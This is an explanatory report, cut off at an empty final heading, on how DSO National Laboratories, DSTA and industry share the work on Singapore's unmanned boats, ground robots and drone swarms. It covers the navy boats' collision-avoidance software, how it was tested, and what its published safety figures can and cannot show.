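# DSO National Laboratories: autonomy and unmanned systems for the Singapore Armed Forces

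## What DSO does and how it shares the work with DSTA and industry

DSO National Laboratories (DSO) is Singapore's national defence research and development organisation. Its engineers work on cryptography, electronic warfare, guided systems and the software that lets boats, ground vehicles and drones move without a crew, chiefly for the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF). Goh Keng Swee, then defence minister, set it up in 1972 with three newly graduated engineers and told them to study electronic warfare, which involves detecting, jamming and deceiving an enemy's radars and radios. The government first acknowledged its existence in 1989 and turned it into a not-for-profit company in 1997. Tham (2022), in *DSO REMAINS INDISPENSABLE TO SAF, CRUCIAL TO FOURTH SERVICE*, put its staff at over 2,000. DSO's own figure of more than 1,700 covers only research scientists and engineers.

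The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), a statutory board established in 2000, buys, integrates and manages equipment for the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) and the SAF. ST Engineering is the national defence manufacturer, and its electronics arm, ST Electronics, built the boat described below. According to MINDEF's official overview, *Defence Science and Technology*, DSO does research and development, DSTA acquires and implements, and a directorate inside the ministry manages the research requirements. In practice these roles overlap, because DSTA also writes software and companies also do research. The best way to learn who does what is to go through the parts of one machine.

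### Why crewless machines, and what "autonomous" means

Singapore's interest in unmanned systems stems from a shortage of people and space. In the 2026 defence budget debate, Chan (2026, *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*) told Parliament that the country conscripts because its small population could never supply a large enough force of regulars and volunteers, and that it has no hinterland to give early warning of an attack. An unmanned patrol boat helps with both problems because it needs fewer sailors and extends surveillance further out to sea.

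Chan also said that unmanned platforms still need manpower, though of different types, and that he would rather call them "remotely piloted platforms". If one person ashore steers one boat, the navy still needs a helmsman but not the rest of the crew. It saves more manpower when one person can supervise several boats, which requires the boats to operate partly on their own.

"Unmanned" means only that no crew is aboard. Under remote control, a person elsewhere chooses each heading and speed and sends them by radio. An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions towards a set task without step-by-step commands, and it may do this for some functions while a person controls others.

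For a boat, the functions form a chain:

- **Sensing.** Radar and cameras detect objects, and software works out where each one is and how it is moving.
- **Planning.** Software predicts which of those objects will come too close and picks a course and speed that avoid them while still serving the mission.
- **Steering.** A controller turns the chosen course into commands to the engines and steering gear, and corrects for wind and current.

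Errors run down the chain. The best planner in the world will not avoid a wooden boat that the radar missed.

### Who built what on VENUS

VENUS is an unmanned surface vessel (USV) that DSO, DSTA, ST Engineering and the Republic of Singapore Navy began developing in 2008. The team won a Defence Technology Prize from MINDEF in 2018. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* on the prize gives an unusually clear public account of how the four partners divided the work.

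ST Engineering Electronics designed the overall system and did most of the sensing. It also developed the shore control and the ship-to-shore communications, which switch to whichever channel has the best link. The hard part of the sensing was merging radar with cameras. A radar usually measures distance well and direction coarsely, while a camera has the opposite strengths, so combining them reduces the error in both measurements. The company worked on suppressing false radar alarms, estimating the size of obstacles, and getting the cameras to start tracking a new object in under a second. In *Contributions of defence scientists recognised* (Chia, 2018), its team leader, Ho Kah Tong, said that two perception layers could track "any surface obstacle". MINDEF lists "near-zero miss" detection by day and night among the design objectives but gives no miss rate.

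DSO's share of the work was planning. It wrote the algorithms for obstacle avoidance and for close-in station-keeping, which means holding a position near a moving vessel. These tasks conflict because the boat has to stay close to one ship and clear of all the others. Singapore's waters also have far more vessels in view than the boat could sensibly react to. MINDEF describes manoeuvre software that identifies which of many obstacles are on an urgent collision course, then moves the boat out of their way. Even in a high-speed pursuit, DSO's algorithms are also meant to follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), the rules on which vessel gives way and how. This is demanding because the quickest route to a fleeing speedboat may cross the bow of a ship that has the right of way.

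DSTA managed the programme and oversaw integration of the navigation, autonomy, safety and sensor systems. Its work with the navy included an automatic launch and recovery system for a towed sonar, so the same hull could scan the seabed for mines.

The navy's part is less clear. MINDEF credits it with technical assessments and feasibility studies alongside DSTA, and one of the four team leaders was a naval officer who managed operations for unmanned systems. The navy very probably set the boat's operational requirements, as a future user normally would, but MINDEF does not say so. The division of work between DSO and ST Engineering is also a little unclear, because MINDEF lists "manoeuvre guidance" among the company's contributions, and that is right next to obstacle avoidance in the chain.

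Besides DSO's algorithms, VENUS ran a collision avoidance module that ST Electronics and a British firm, H Scientific, jointly developed for H Scientific's SPECTRE remote control system. They presented the trial results in Singapore on 24 February 2011. According to Shephard Media's *H Scientific, ST Electronics carry out collision avoidance sea trials*, the operator marks out exclusion zones around fixed and moving obstacles, with longer zones ahead of the moving ones. When the boat is about to enter a zone, the module takes over speed and steering, guides the boat around the zone, and then returns it to its original track. The longer zones make sense because passing just in front of a moving ship's bow is more dangerous than passing behind its stern. But keeping out of zones is simpler than following COLREGs, under which the right move depends on whether two vessels are meeting head-on,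 crossing or overtaking.

In the module's second mode, SPECTRE sent the mission status to a separate processor, which kept its own database of obstacles and plotted a modified track. H Scientific designed the interface for other suppliers' software. The interface would have been an obvious way to add DSO's algorithms, but neither Shephard Media nor MINDEF connects the two, and DSO may have developed its work separately.

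MINDEF calls VENUS "fully autonomous", while ST Engineering's product page, *VENUS Unmanned Surface Vessel (VENUS USV)*, lists control stations and a secure datalink as parts of the same system. The two descriptions are consistent if "fully autonomous" refers to navigation. MINDEF's technical notes use the phrase this way, to cover sensor processing, collision avoidance, station-keeping and control, so it should not be read as a claim of broader autonomy.

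The navy tried a version called Venus 16 in 2015 during Exercise Highcrest, a maritime security exercise. In the scenario, an unmanned boat set out to intercept a speedboat heading for a key installation on the coast (Army Recognition, *Republic of Singapore Navy Venus 16 USV capabilities tested during joint exercise*). The same four partners later developed the Maritime Security USV that the navy now has on patrol (DSTA, *Breaking Waves and Boundaries*, 2023).

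### Engineers in the field, and software from abroad

VENUS took ten years from first work to winning a prize, and ministers now want things to move faster. In March 2025, then defence minister Ng Eng Hen described "technology adaptation teams" of combatants and engineers who fit new technology to problems on the ground (Ng, 2025, *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*). At Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's annual exercise in Queensland, the teams had to extend the range of communications, so they flew a 5G base station on a drone.

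The 2025 exercise went further, with over 100 engineers from DSTA, DSO and industry working alongside more than 400 military personnel, according to The Star's *Singapore Armed Forces showcase air-land integration at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025). DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* (2025) describes DSTA engineers embedded with Army troops, trialling over 20 new applications and fixing faults within days. DSTA's chief executive also told Nishanth P, in *Singapore's DSTA leverages industry partnerships to advance emerging defence technologies*, that the agency places engineers inside SAF units in Singapore. DSO engineers were certainly at the exercise, but their number and role are much less clear than those of DSTA's engineers.

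DSTA has also worked with foreign companies on autonomy. In March 2025, it and the air force agreed with Anduril, an American defence company, to explore teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft. According to Asian Military Review's *Singapore lines up Anduril and ShieldAI for advanced autonomy* (2025), the plan is to use Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy software to build collaborative behaviours for undisclosed systems, then test them in simulation demonstrations through 2026. DSTA and the air force also partnered with Shield AI, another American firm, to develop AI for autonomous flight using its Hivemind software.

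Shield AI, DSTA and the air force expanded their deal in February 2026. Shield AI supplies a software development kit, which DSTA and the air force use to design, test and deploy mission autonomy on their own. According to the company's statement, carried by ASDNews as *Shield AI, RSAF, and DSTA Expand Partnership to Progressively Field Autonomy Capabilities*, the resulting software can route a drone around no-fly zones, avoid threats and react to unexpected conditions without human intervention. Shield AI's president, whose company sells the kit, said Singapore was on its way to "true sovereign autonomy", but that sovereignty is fairly limited because Singapore is building on a foreign company's kit. Still, DSTA's then chief executive, Ng Chad-Son, called the ability to develop and field mission autonomy independently "a priority", so DSTA shares the ambition.

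That same week, on 5 February, Shield AI and ST Engineering signed a memorandum of understanding to put Hivemind on ST Engineering's platforms. A company spokesperson said Hivemind might also go into MUMTOS, ST Engineering's operating system for teams of crewed and uncrewed machines (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms*). MUMTOS can connect small drones, ground vehicles and unmanned boats. If Hivemind is added, imported autonomy software could run on the kind of vessel DSO wrote the planner for.

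### What is left for DSO?

None of these three announcements mentions DSO, and some of what Singapore is buying competes with what DSO makes, as does some of DSTA's in-house work. DSO has its own swarm algorithms, which it loads onto each drone so that the group can share out a task (Pioneer, *INSIDE THE HIVE MIND OF DSO'S DRONES*). DSTA has developed a control system that lets one operator run a fleet of surveillance drones and is also meant for ground robots and unmanned boats (DSTA, *Driving Tech Innovations at Speed*, 2026). For an exercise in September 2025, DSTA also added its own module for autonomous swarm search to a commercial drone, the Ascent Spirit (De Souza, *EX FORGING SABRE RAMPS UP USE OF UNMANNED ASSETS*, 2025).

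Official policy leaves a role for DSO in general terms. Chan said the rule is to buy the most cost-effective system, and to develop one in Singapore where the country needs more resilience or has unusual requirements. He said DSO and DSTA together hold expertise "that money cannot buy". MINDEF's overview lists robotics among the fields in which Singapore develops its own technology, and quotes former president S. R. Nathan on the need to do such work in strict secrecy.

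Anything more specific is inference. Navigation in the Singapore Strait looks like a good candidate for DSO to keep, because the traffic is unusually dense, the rules of the road bind every vessel, and DSTA's two American agreements are both with the air force. Classified work is another candidate, because a ministry is unlikely to build a secret system on a kit that it shares with the vendor's other customers. DSO could also test autonomy software that others write. Tham describes a DSO project on image recognition that still works when an enemy adds patterns to an object to fool the software, and anyone who buys autonomy from outside needs people who know how to attack it. DSO publishes so little that its absence from the announcements is weak evidence either way.

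The argument that DSO's role will shrink rests mostly on speed. Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong said that firms such as Anduril thrive by "outpacing" traditional suppliers, and that DSTA must focus at least as much on how fast it can bring in new systems as on its traditional strengths (Mothership, 2025). Shield AI says it refined its software kit within six months in response to Singaporean feedback. VENUS took ten years, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because a software kit doesn't need a hull or sea trials among merchant ships. But if the SAF comes to value quick revision more than a close fit to local conditions, more routine autonomy work will probably go to DSTA and its suppliers.

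### Where the public evidence comes from

Outsiders have three kinds of evidence for judging this work, nearly all of it produced by the people who made or bought the systems. The most substantial is the testing of the Maritime Security USV in simulation and at sea, where the developers report on their own software. Next are demonstrations of ground robots and drone swarms, which reach the public mainly through DSTA's website and Pioneer, the SAF's own magazine, for which Tham, Chia and De Souza all wrote. The third kind is official statements, in ministers' speeches and MINDEF's fact sheets, which are the main source on policy and on who did what.

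The trade press provides less independent evidence than the number of titles suggests. Shephard Media names H Scientific as its source for the 2011 trials, and the ASDNews item is Shield AI's own announcement. Secrecy also limits what is publicly known. At the 2025 Defence Technology Prize ceremony, where a DSO team was among the winners, Chan (2025), in *Keynote Address by Minister for Defence Mr Chan Chun Sing*, said that "we do not go into the details of each project".

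## Simulation, sea trials and patrols of the navy's unmanned boats

Since January 2025 the Republic of Singapore Navy (RSN) has run uncrewed patrols of the Singapore Strait with its Maritime Security Unmanned Surface Vessel (MARSEC USV). The boat is 16.9 metres long and 5.2 metres wide, displaces 30 tonnes, and can exceed 25 knots and stay at sea for more than 36 hours. According to MINDEF's *The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised*, two people operate it remotely, while the littoral mission vessel, a small warship that does similar work, needs a base crew of 23. The operators control the weapons and loudhailer from shore, and the boat navigates itself.

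DSO helped DSTA write the boats' navigation software, Collision Detection and Collision Avoidance (CDCA), because DSTA judged that no USV on the market could cope autonomously with the more than 1,000 ships that pass through the Strait each day. DSTA engineer Tan Shu Jun explained this in the agency's *Cultivating Interest in Emerging Tech* (2021). MINDEF credits both organisations with the software and doesn't specify which did what, except that the early simulations ran in DSO's laboratories.

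### How CDCA steers around other ships

An operator sets a patrol path, and the boat follows it until another vessel gets in the way. According to Koh (2021), writing in Pioneer, the software detects surrounding vessels, predicts their movement, computes a manoeuvre, and then returns the boat to its path. DSO has not published the algorithm, so the account of tracking and prediction below follows standard practice in the field. CDCA probably works in a similar way.

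The boat uses radar and 360-degree cameras to detect objects on the water, and navigation charts to locate shallows and shipping lanes. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Differential GPS gives the boat's own position, using a fixed station to correct errors in the satellite signal. The overlap between radar, cameras and AIS is useful because AIS covers only vessels with a working transmitter, so a small fishing boat may appear only on radar or camera.

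Next, the software turns separate detections into tracks. Two radar echoes a few seconds apart may come from one ship, and an AIS message from the same direction may belong to that ship too. Once the software has matched them, it calculates the ship's course and speed from the change in position. A wrong match can merge two neighbouring boats into one track, with a course that neither is steering.

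Predicting how close another ship will come is mostly geometry. Let *r* be the other ship's position relative to the boat, and *v* its velocity relative to the boat. If neither vessel turns or changes speed, they will be closest after a time *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|², at a distance of |*r* + *vt*|. Sailors call this the closest point of approach. The boat needs to act when that distance is short and only minutes away, but it can deal with most of the other ships in view later.

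The weak point is the assumption that vessels won't turn, since a ferry will turn towards its terminal and a tanker will turn at a bend in the shipping lane. Koh reports that the engineers studied years of traffic patterns in the Strait before designing the algorithm, and these turns may be one reason why.

Finally, the software picks a manoeuvre. Under COLREGs, two powered vessels meeting head-on both turn right, and an overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it is passing. When two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. Within those rules, the planner must still choose how wide a berth to give, and a wider berth takes more time. *Toward Safe Autonomy at Sea* (Lima, Bisinotto and Tannuri, 2025) tested several avoidance methods on the water and concluded that the best choice depends on how much an operator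 values safety margin over an efficient route.

### A worked crossing

This example illustrates the geometry and the rules. It is not DSO's algorithm.

Suppose the boat is heading north at 20 knots. A ship 2 nautical miles to the east and 2 to the north is heading west, also at 20 knots. Both are 2 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in 6 minutes. The ship is on the boat's starboard side, so the boat must give way.

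The boat turns 60 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed. Relative to the boat, the ship now moves west at 37.3 knots and south at 10 knots. The formula puts the closest approach at about 1.4 miles, just under 4 minutes after the turn. By then the ship has crossed ahead, and the boat passes behind it.

A 60-degree turn to port would also produce a closest distance of 1.4 miles, so a planner that compared only distances would rate the two turns equally. But the port turn would take the boat across the ship's bow, which a give-way vessel must avoid under COLREGs if it can, and the two vessels would keep converging for 14 minutes. The planner must also check the return to the patrol path, because the gap would shrink again, to about 1.2 miles, if the boat turned back north at the moment of closest approach.

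In the Strait, a third ship may be to starboard. The COLREGs also don't specify the distance at which a vessel must start its turn, so the engineers have to choose one.

### "AI-driven" or "rules-based"?

In March 2021 MINDEF called CDCA an "Artificial Intelligence-driven system". By February 2025 it was using the term "rules-based", and Tham (2025), in *Navy's unmanned vessels patrolling S'pore waters*, called the system "rules-based Artificial Intelligence". MINDEF has not explained the change. Probably only the wording changed, since AI has long included programs that follow hand-written rules and the ministry's two descriptions otherwise match almost line for line, but the system may also have been redesigned.

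A boat that follows written rules fails differently from one that learns its behaviour from data. With written rules, engineers can trace a bad turn to the rule that caused it, change that rule and rerun the same tests. Other crews can also predict what the boat will do, which is the advantage that MINDEF stresses. A system that learns from data might handle situations nobody anticipated, but it's much harder to find out why it made a particular turn.

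A rules-based design requires someone to turn every rule into numbers. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues note in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* that COLREGs are written for human operators and leave room for interpretation, which makes compliance hard to measure. For example, a programmer needs a figure in seconds or metres for "ample time", which a captain can judge. The rules for crossing and overtaking also deal with pairs of vessels, so in crowded water the boat may have to hold its course for one ship and turn for another at the same time.

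Other ships break the rules as well. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREGs violations were the largest contributing factor. A boat that obeys the rules perfectly and expects other ships to do the same will eventually meet a ship that breaks them.

A rules-based planner still depends on sensor data. In January 2026, DSTA and Korean Register, which certifies ships, agreed to develop a way to test AI-based perception software for USVs, according to MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026). They did not name the MARSEC USV, but a year after its patrols began, DSTA evidently thought that methods for checking perception needed more work.

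### From recorded traffic to uncrewed patrols

The engineers first collected traffic data from the Strait and used it to design and test the algorithm. They ran simulations for more than nine months, until the runs were free of collisions, before installing CDCA on the boats. An initial sea trial with a safety crew aboard took another nine months. DSO researcher Bay Zi Jing told Koh that the work also drew on over ten years of earlier research, and that a previous version of CDCA was already on the navy's first mine-clearing USV.

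In March 2021 MINDEF declared the boats ready for fully autonomous sea trials, which the navy expected to finish by the end of that year. Uncrewed patrols began three years after that. *Singapore begins uncrewed deployments of MARSEC USV* (Rahmat, 2025) reports that the boats began operating in 2023 with two people aboard throughout each mission. *Singapore USVs begin uncrewed patrols in busy waterways* (Naval News) reports that the navy used the time to fine-tune operations and assess how the boats interacted with other vessels. It isn't public whether the delay reflects caution or trouble with the software. The size of the fleet is also slightly uncertain. Koh reports four boats in the 2021 trial and Tham reports four in service in February 2025, but Naval News counted three delivered at that time and a fourth still to come.

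No international standard existed for testing an unmanned boat, so DSTA and the navy wrote their own verification and validation framework. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. DSTA's *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025) describes how they borrowed methods from other kinds of autonomous machine and asked foreign experts to review the approach. Naval News names three of the bodies consulted: the French defence procurement agency, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN). The public accounts describe these experts commenting on the method, but not testing CDCA themselves.

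MINDEF reported in February 2025 that CDCA had completed over 12 million km in simulation with no collisions, "equivalent to 26 years of real-world testing". At sea, the boats had logged over 1,000 hours of autonomous operation without needing human intervention.

### How much do the figures prove?

MINDEF's figure of 26 years is the time one boat would take to cover 12 million km running nonstop at about 28 knots, which is probably close to its top speed. At 10 knots, the same distance would take about 74 years. MINDEF could therefore have claimed a larger number without telling outsiders any more about how demanding the tests were.

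The records of no collisions in 12 million km and no interventions in 1,000 hours are more informative, and a standard calculation gives upper limits on the underlying rates. If collisions happen at a steady average rate λ per kilometre, the chance of having none in *D* kilometres is e^(−λ*D*). Setting that chance to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/*D*, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The limits are therefore one collision per 4 million km and, by the same calculation in hours, one intervention per 333 hours.

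These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower, but the limits allow for more incidents than "zero" suggests. At one intervention per 333 hours, an operator would have to step in on about one in nine 36-hour patrols. At one collision per 4 million km, a fleet of four boats running nonstop at 28 knots would have a collision roughly every two years. Real patrols are surely slower and less constant, so collisions would be rarer. MINDEF gives no comparable rate for crewed patrol boats, so it is hard to say what rate would be good.

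The calculation also assumes that the tests resembled real patrols and that one version of the software covered the whole distance. MINDEF says the 12 million km followed "an extensive development and testing process", which suggests that the software was finished by then but doesn't confirm it. Nearly all the evidence on collisions comes from simulation. Even at a constant 25 knots, 1,000 hours at sea would cover about 46,000 km, less than half a percent of the simulated distance.

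That makes the simulator's handling of other ships important. Tham reports that the runs used "real-time traffic data". If real ships' tracks moved around a virtual boat, the ships could not respond to it. This would make the test harder than real traffic in one way, because no ship would give way to the boat, but too easy in another, because no ship would misread the boat's intentions and turn into its path.

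The alternative is to give every simulated ship its own behaviour. Collision-free kilometres are much stronger evidence of the unmanned boat's ability if some of these ships turn late or ignore COLREGs, because ships that follow the rules do much of the avoiding themselves. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2022) describes a project with the pilotage and towage company PSA Marine that models surrounding ships as agents with learned and partly unpredictable behaviour. MINDEF has not said whether DSO's simulator does anything similar.

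Distance is a poor measure of how thoroughly CDCA was tested. A few hundred metres among ferries and anchored tankers may test the system far more than a kilometre of empty water at night. It would be more useful to know the number of encounters, how close the boat came in each, and how often the other vessel manoeuvred improperly. It would also help to know whether the simulator gave CDCA the true positions of other ships or imitated a radar that sometimes misses them. If it gave true positions, the 12 million km tested the planner but not the sensors.

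Sea trials fill part of this gap. Tham says they ran by day and night and in all weather, so they tested real sensors in rain and darkness. But staging near-collisions with real ships is dangerous, and avoidance software matters most in those situations. *Development of recommendations for digital testing of MASS*, on autonomous ships in Singapore, presents simulation as the way to test high-risk scenarios that are impractical at sea. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel propose having a real vessel on the water interact with virtual ones. This would test the real engines and steering in simulated collisions that can't hurt anybody. MINDEF doesn't mention any similar testing for the MARSEC USV.

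By now the navy should have much better evidence of its own. Four boats at sea half the time would log about 17,500 hours a year, and two years of that without an intervention would lower the upper limit on the intervention rate from one per 333 hours to about one per 11,000. No such figures appear to be public. In February 2026 Chan told Parliament that unmanned vessels were patrolling the Strait together with crewed ones, but he gave no figures for hours, interventions or near misses. There is no obvious public report of a collision, which is mildly reassuring, though a minor collision with a small boat might never be reported in the press.

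### A testbed in the Netherlands

The closest thing to an outside examination is a project that DSTA and COMMIT, the Dutch defence ministry's procurement and IT organisation, commissioned from MARIN. MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (May 2026) describes a year and a half of work on a simulator that can test different avoidance systems on the same large set of scenarios. MARIN chose the scenarios with help from experienced seafarers and AIS data from two quite different sea areas. It scores each system on safe navigation, COLREGs compliance and operational performance.

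Separate scores would reveal problems that a collision count misses. In the crossing above, the port and starboard turns would score the same for distance but very differently for compliance. A boat that avoided every ship by stopping would appear safe but make no progress, which should show in its performance score.

MARIN ran two avoidance systems through the testbed, partly to see whether the scores were specific and easy enough to explain. A published example shows side by side how the two systems respond when a USV heading north meets three vessels on a collision course. MARIN does not identify the systems or give their scores. DSTA paid for the testbed, so it probably tried CDCA on it, but this is a guess.

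MARIN also calls the testbed a proof of concept and plans a follow-up project for certification bodies. No certificate exists yet, so the MARSEC USV could not have earned one before it went on patrol. If DSTA published CDCA's scores and the scenarios behind them, outsiders would learn more than they can from another 12 million km.

### The mine-clearing boats

The navy's next USVs will hunt mines. MINDEF awarded the contracts to ST Engineering, which announced them in May 2025 and cut the first steel on 13 November. Deliveries start in 2027. According to the Republic of Singapore Navy's *RSN Begins Construction of Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vessels (MCM USV)* (2025), each boat will carry either a towed sonar to search the seabed or a system to identify and destroy mines, so one boat can search while another clears. A small team will operate each boat remotely, whereas the present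 Bedok-class minehunters need at least 30 people aboard.

DSO has no stated role in these boats. The navy doesn't name it, and Naval News' *Singapore begins construction of Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2025) lists only two French subcontractors, Thales for the mine warfare system and Exail for the drones aboard. However, DSO's earlier work with the navy suggests that it may be involved. *RSN'S NEXT WAVE* (Tham, 2021) names DSO and DSTA as the navy's partners in trials of unmanned vessels, including trials for mine clearance. Bay said that year that the upgraded CDCA would eventually go onto the existing mine-clearing USV, and the navy says its experience with the MARSEC USV has shaped the new design. The new boats will have to get through the same traffic, so some descendant of CDCA will quite likely steer them.

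If so, the MARSEC test figures will only partly apply. A boat towing a sonar cannot swing 60 degrees to starboard at 20 knots. COLREGs also class a vessel engaged in mine clearance as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, and other powered vessels must keep out of its way. In the crossing example, the ship would then have to give way, and the software would have to judge whether the ship's crew had noticed.

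## Field demonstrations of ground robots and drone swarms

DSO engineers have worked on ground robots since at least the mid-2000s and on drone swarms since about 2012. A robot entering an unfamiliar building has to map it as it goes. It may have no equivalent of the satellite positioning, chart, and AIS broadcasts from most nearby ships that a patrol boat has in the Singapore Strait.

There is less evidence for the ground robots and drone swarms than for the boats. MINDEF published distances and hours for CDCA, but the descriptions of the robot and swarm demonstrations include hardly any figures on performance.

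### The V15 and the driverless truck

In 2017 DSO presented a driverless vehicle and a small drone, the V15, as a team. The drone flies ahead to check the route, and the vehicle follows, perhaps carrying supplies. The V15 needs only a square metre for take-off and landing, according to *Unmanned surveillance team*, a Straits Times graphic based on information from DSO.

The drone can also land on the vehicle while the vehicle is moving. Mynewsdesk's *Cutting-edge drones and unmanned vehicles to boost Singapore's surveillance capabilities*, a Channel NewsAsia report that DSO reposted, explains that the drone's vision sensors home in on a board on the vehicle's roof. Systems of this kind usually store the board's true size, so they can calculate its distance and angle from how it looks in the image.

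At that stage the vehicle was a commercial pick-up truck that steered by laser or by camera, and the team was still working on combining the two. DSO engineer Stephen Chai said the vehicle's ability to navigate without GPS was the first of its kind worldwide. That is hard to accept as stated, because *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dates the first robots that explored real places on their own to the early 1990s, and one of those mapped an office using sonar. Chai may have meant something narrower, such as software that fits many vehicles, since he also said the team had tested it on everything from a robot vacuum cleaner to an armoured troop carrier.

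Kelvin Wong, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, told Channel NewsAsia that the V15's technology was "nothing groundbreaking", but noted the level of control and integration with the other vehicle. This is one of very few outside opinions on this work.

In 2018, a V15 prototype dropped fast and landed hard at an overseas demonstration. "We actually failed quite badly in front of our CEO," its test pilot says in *DSO DRONE ENGINEER FLIES HIGH* (Koh, 2022). The team found and fixed the fault, and the V15 later became a standard Army drone. It can now fly for three hours and up to 15 km from its operator, and its DSO developers won a Defence Technology Prize in 2024 (Foo, 2024, *Flying High with Defence Innovation*). DSTA's *Fact Sheet Headquarters Sense and Strike Platforms* credits the aircraft jointly to the Army, DSO, DSTA and ST Engineering.

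*Exercise Wallaby 2025* (Jong, 2025) reports that the Army flew six V15s at a time during the exercise, and MINDEF lists them as supporting live firing by rocket artillery. Repeated use by soldiers is much better evidence than a single demonstration in front of visitors, but it is evidence only about the aircraft. The V15 flies between waypoints that a soldier sets, and none of these later accounts mentions it landing on a moving vehicle.

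### How Foxhound maps an unknown place

By 2022 DSO had a wheeled robot called Foxhound, which crosses rough ground and avoids obstacles without an operator, GPS or an existing map. Edward Rankin, who leads the team, says in *DSO'S ROBOT "DOGS" LEAD THE WAY* (Tham, 2022) that the robot both plans and carries out its own behaviour. Earlier vehicles needed someone nearby with a remote control.

Real-Time Spatial Mapping is DSO's name for what is usually called simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds a map and works out its own position on it at the same time. DSO has not published its version, so the following describes the textbook method.

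A laser scanner, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times the reflections. Each reflection gives the distance to one point, and a full sweep gives thousands of points. After the robot moves a little, most of the next sweep shows the same walls and trees from a slightly different place. The software works out how the robot moved by finding the shift and rotation that best lay the new sweep over the old one. It then adds any points that were previously out of sight to the map.

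Each alignment is slightly wrong, and the errors add up. A heading error of one degree puts the robot 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres, and everything it maps from there will be misplaced too. The software can measure the accumulated error and spread a correction back along the whole route only if the robot returns to somewhere it has already mapped, which does not happen on a one-way trip.

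In a long, plain corridor, every lidar sweep looks alike, so the software can't calculate how far the robot has moved. A camera helps there because it can pick up door signs and stains on the wall. Lidar works better in the dark. Foxhound's team merged data from both sensors, completing work that Chai's colleagues were still doing in 2017.

### Merging the view from the ground with the view from the air

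The team then sent Foxhound and a drone into an unknown area, and the pair built a single 3D map in close to real time. Rankin said the first difficulty was the difference in viewing height. A drone sees roofs and treetops, while a ground robot sees doors and tree trunks. Two maps with nothing in common can't be joined, so the machines have to work close enough together for their views to overlap.

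DSO used AI techniques to find features that appear in both views. Once the software has enough of them, joining the maps is a standard calculation. If the same *n* features lie at positions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ in the ground map and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ in the drone's map, the software looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that minimize the sum of |*Rp*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ|². Three features that don't lie on one line are enough in principle, but more are better because every position contains some error.

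Finding true matches is harder than the calculation. If a street has two identical warehouses, the software may match a corner of one with a corner of the other and place the drone's half of the map one building away from where it belongs. Wang and colleagues list such mistaken matches among the main difficulties for teams of robots. They also note that robots must exchange a lot of data to correct their positions, often over radio links with limited range and capacity.

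Tham calls the combined map "highly accurate" but gives no error in metres. Checking this would require comparing the map with an independent survey of the same area, and DSO has not said whether anyone did so.

### Why legs make it harder

In late 2021, DSO added Harrier, a roughly dog-shaped robot with four legs. It can climb stairs and squeeze through narrow corridors, so it suits indoor use, where Foxhound is too big to be much use. According to Tham, getting Foxhound's autonomy to work on Harrier took "many failed attempts".

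Elaina Koh, the DSO engineer who led that work, said that Harrier's weight sits high on its legs and that its rolling and pitching affect the mapping. If the body tips forward by 5 degrees and the software doesn't detect it, a point 10 metres ahead shifts by almost 0.9 metres, and the map shows a level floor as a ramp.

The tilt also changes during each sweep, so the points at the start and end of a sweep come from slightly different poses. Software can correct for this if it has a good estimate of the motion, but the correction takes computing power. *Present and Future of SLAM in Extreme Underground Environments* (2022) describes one team that corrected the sweeps on its ground robots but not on its drones, which produced worse maps but got their position estimates sooner. Legged robots also can't estimate distance by counting wheel turns, as wheeled robots can. They have to infer it from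 their joints, and the estimate can be wrong when their feet slip.

In July 2022, Tham wrote that Harrier would help "once mission-ready". What happened to it after that isn't public. At Exercise Forging Sabre in 2023, the SAF tested a robot dog that used lidar to explore rooms, as Harrier is meant to do, but Teo's *SAF tests robodogs, drone swarms at US exercise* credits the Army and DSTA with developing it. Neither that article nor the official accounts of Wallaby 2025 mention Foxhound or Harrier by name.

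Perhaps the Army now prefers to adapt robots from the market. In July 2026 a DSTA team won a public service award for "Robotics as a Service", a scheme that lets the SAF try the latest commercial robots quickly (DSTA's *Receiving Recognition at the Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026)). DSO's mapping software could still run on such machines, since Chai's team designed it to move between vehicles, but nobody has said that it does.

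### DSO's swarm

DSO's operator gives a whole group of drones a task, and software on the drones coordinates which of them will do it and how. In most drone formations, someone programs each aircraft's path in advance. Jennifer Kwan, who leads the project, compared DSO's approach to asking passengers to spread out in a bus. The conductor doesn't have to tell each person where to stand, and the others can still manage if someone gets off.

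Kwan told Pioneer in 2022 that the research had started about ten years earlier, when drones were not yet good enough to run the algorithms. The team also built a digital twin, a simulation it could use to test the swarm's behaviour before a flight. A digital twin is good for finding faults in the logic, such as two drones choosing the same spot, but less good for finding those caused by wind or radio, unless the engineers have modelled these well.

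The first field test came in late 2019. The drones spread out in a holding area, then sent the most suitable ones to carry out surveillance while the others rearranged themselves. Pioneer reports that the swarm met its objectives, but not how many drones flew or how often the team repeated the test. It also describes the technology as not yet mature. DSO does not appear to have published a technical paper on the method.

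### How drones can divide a task without a leader

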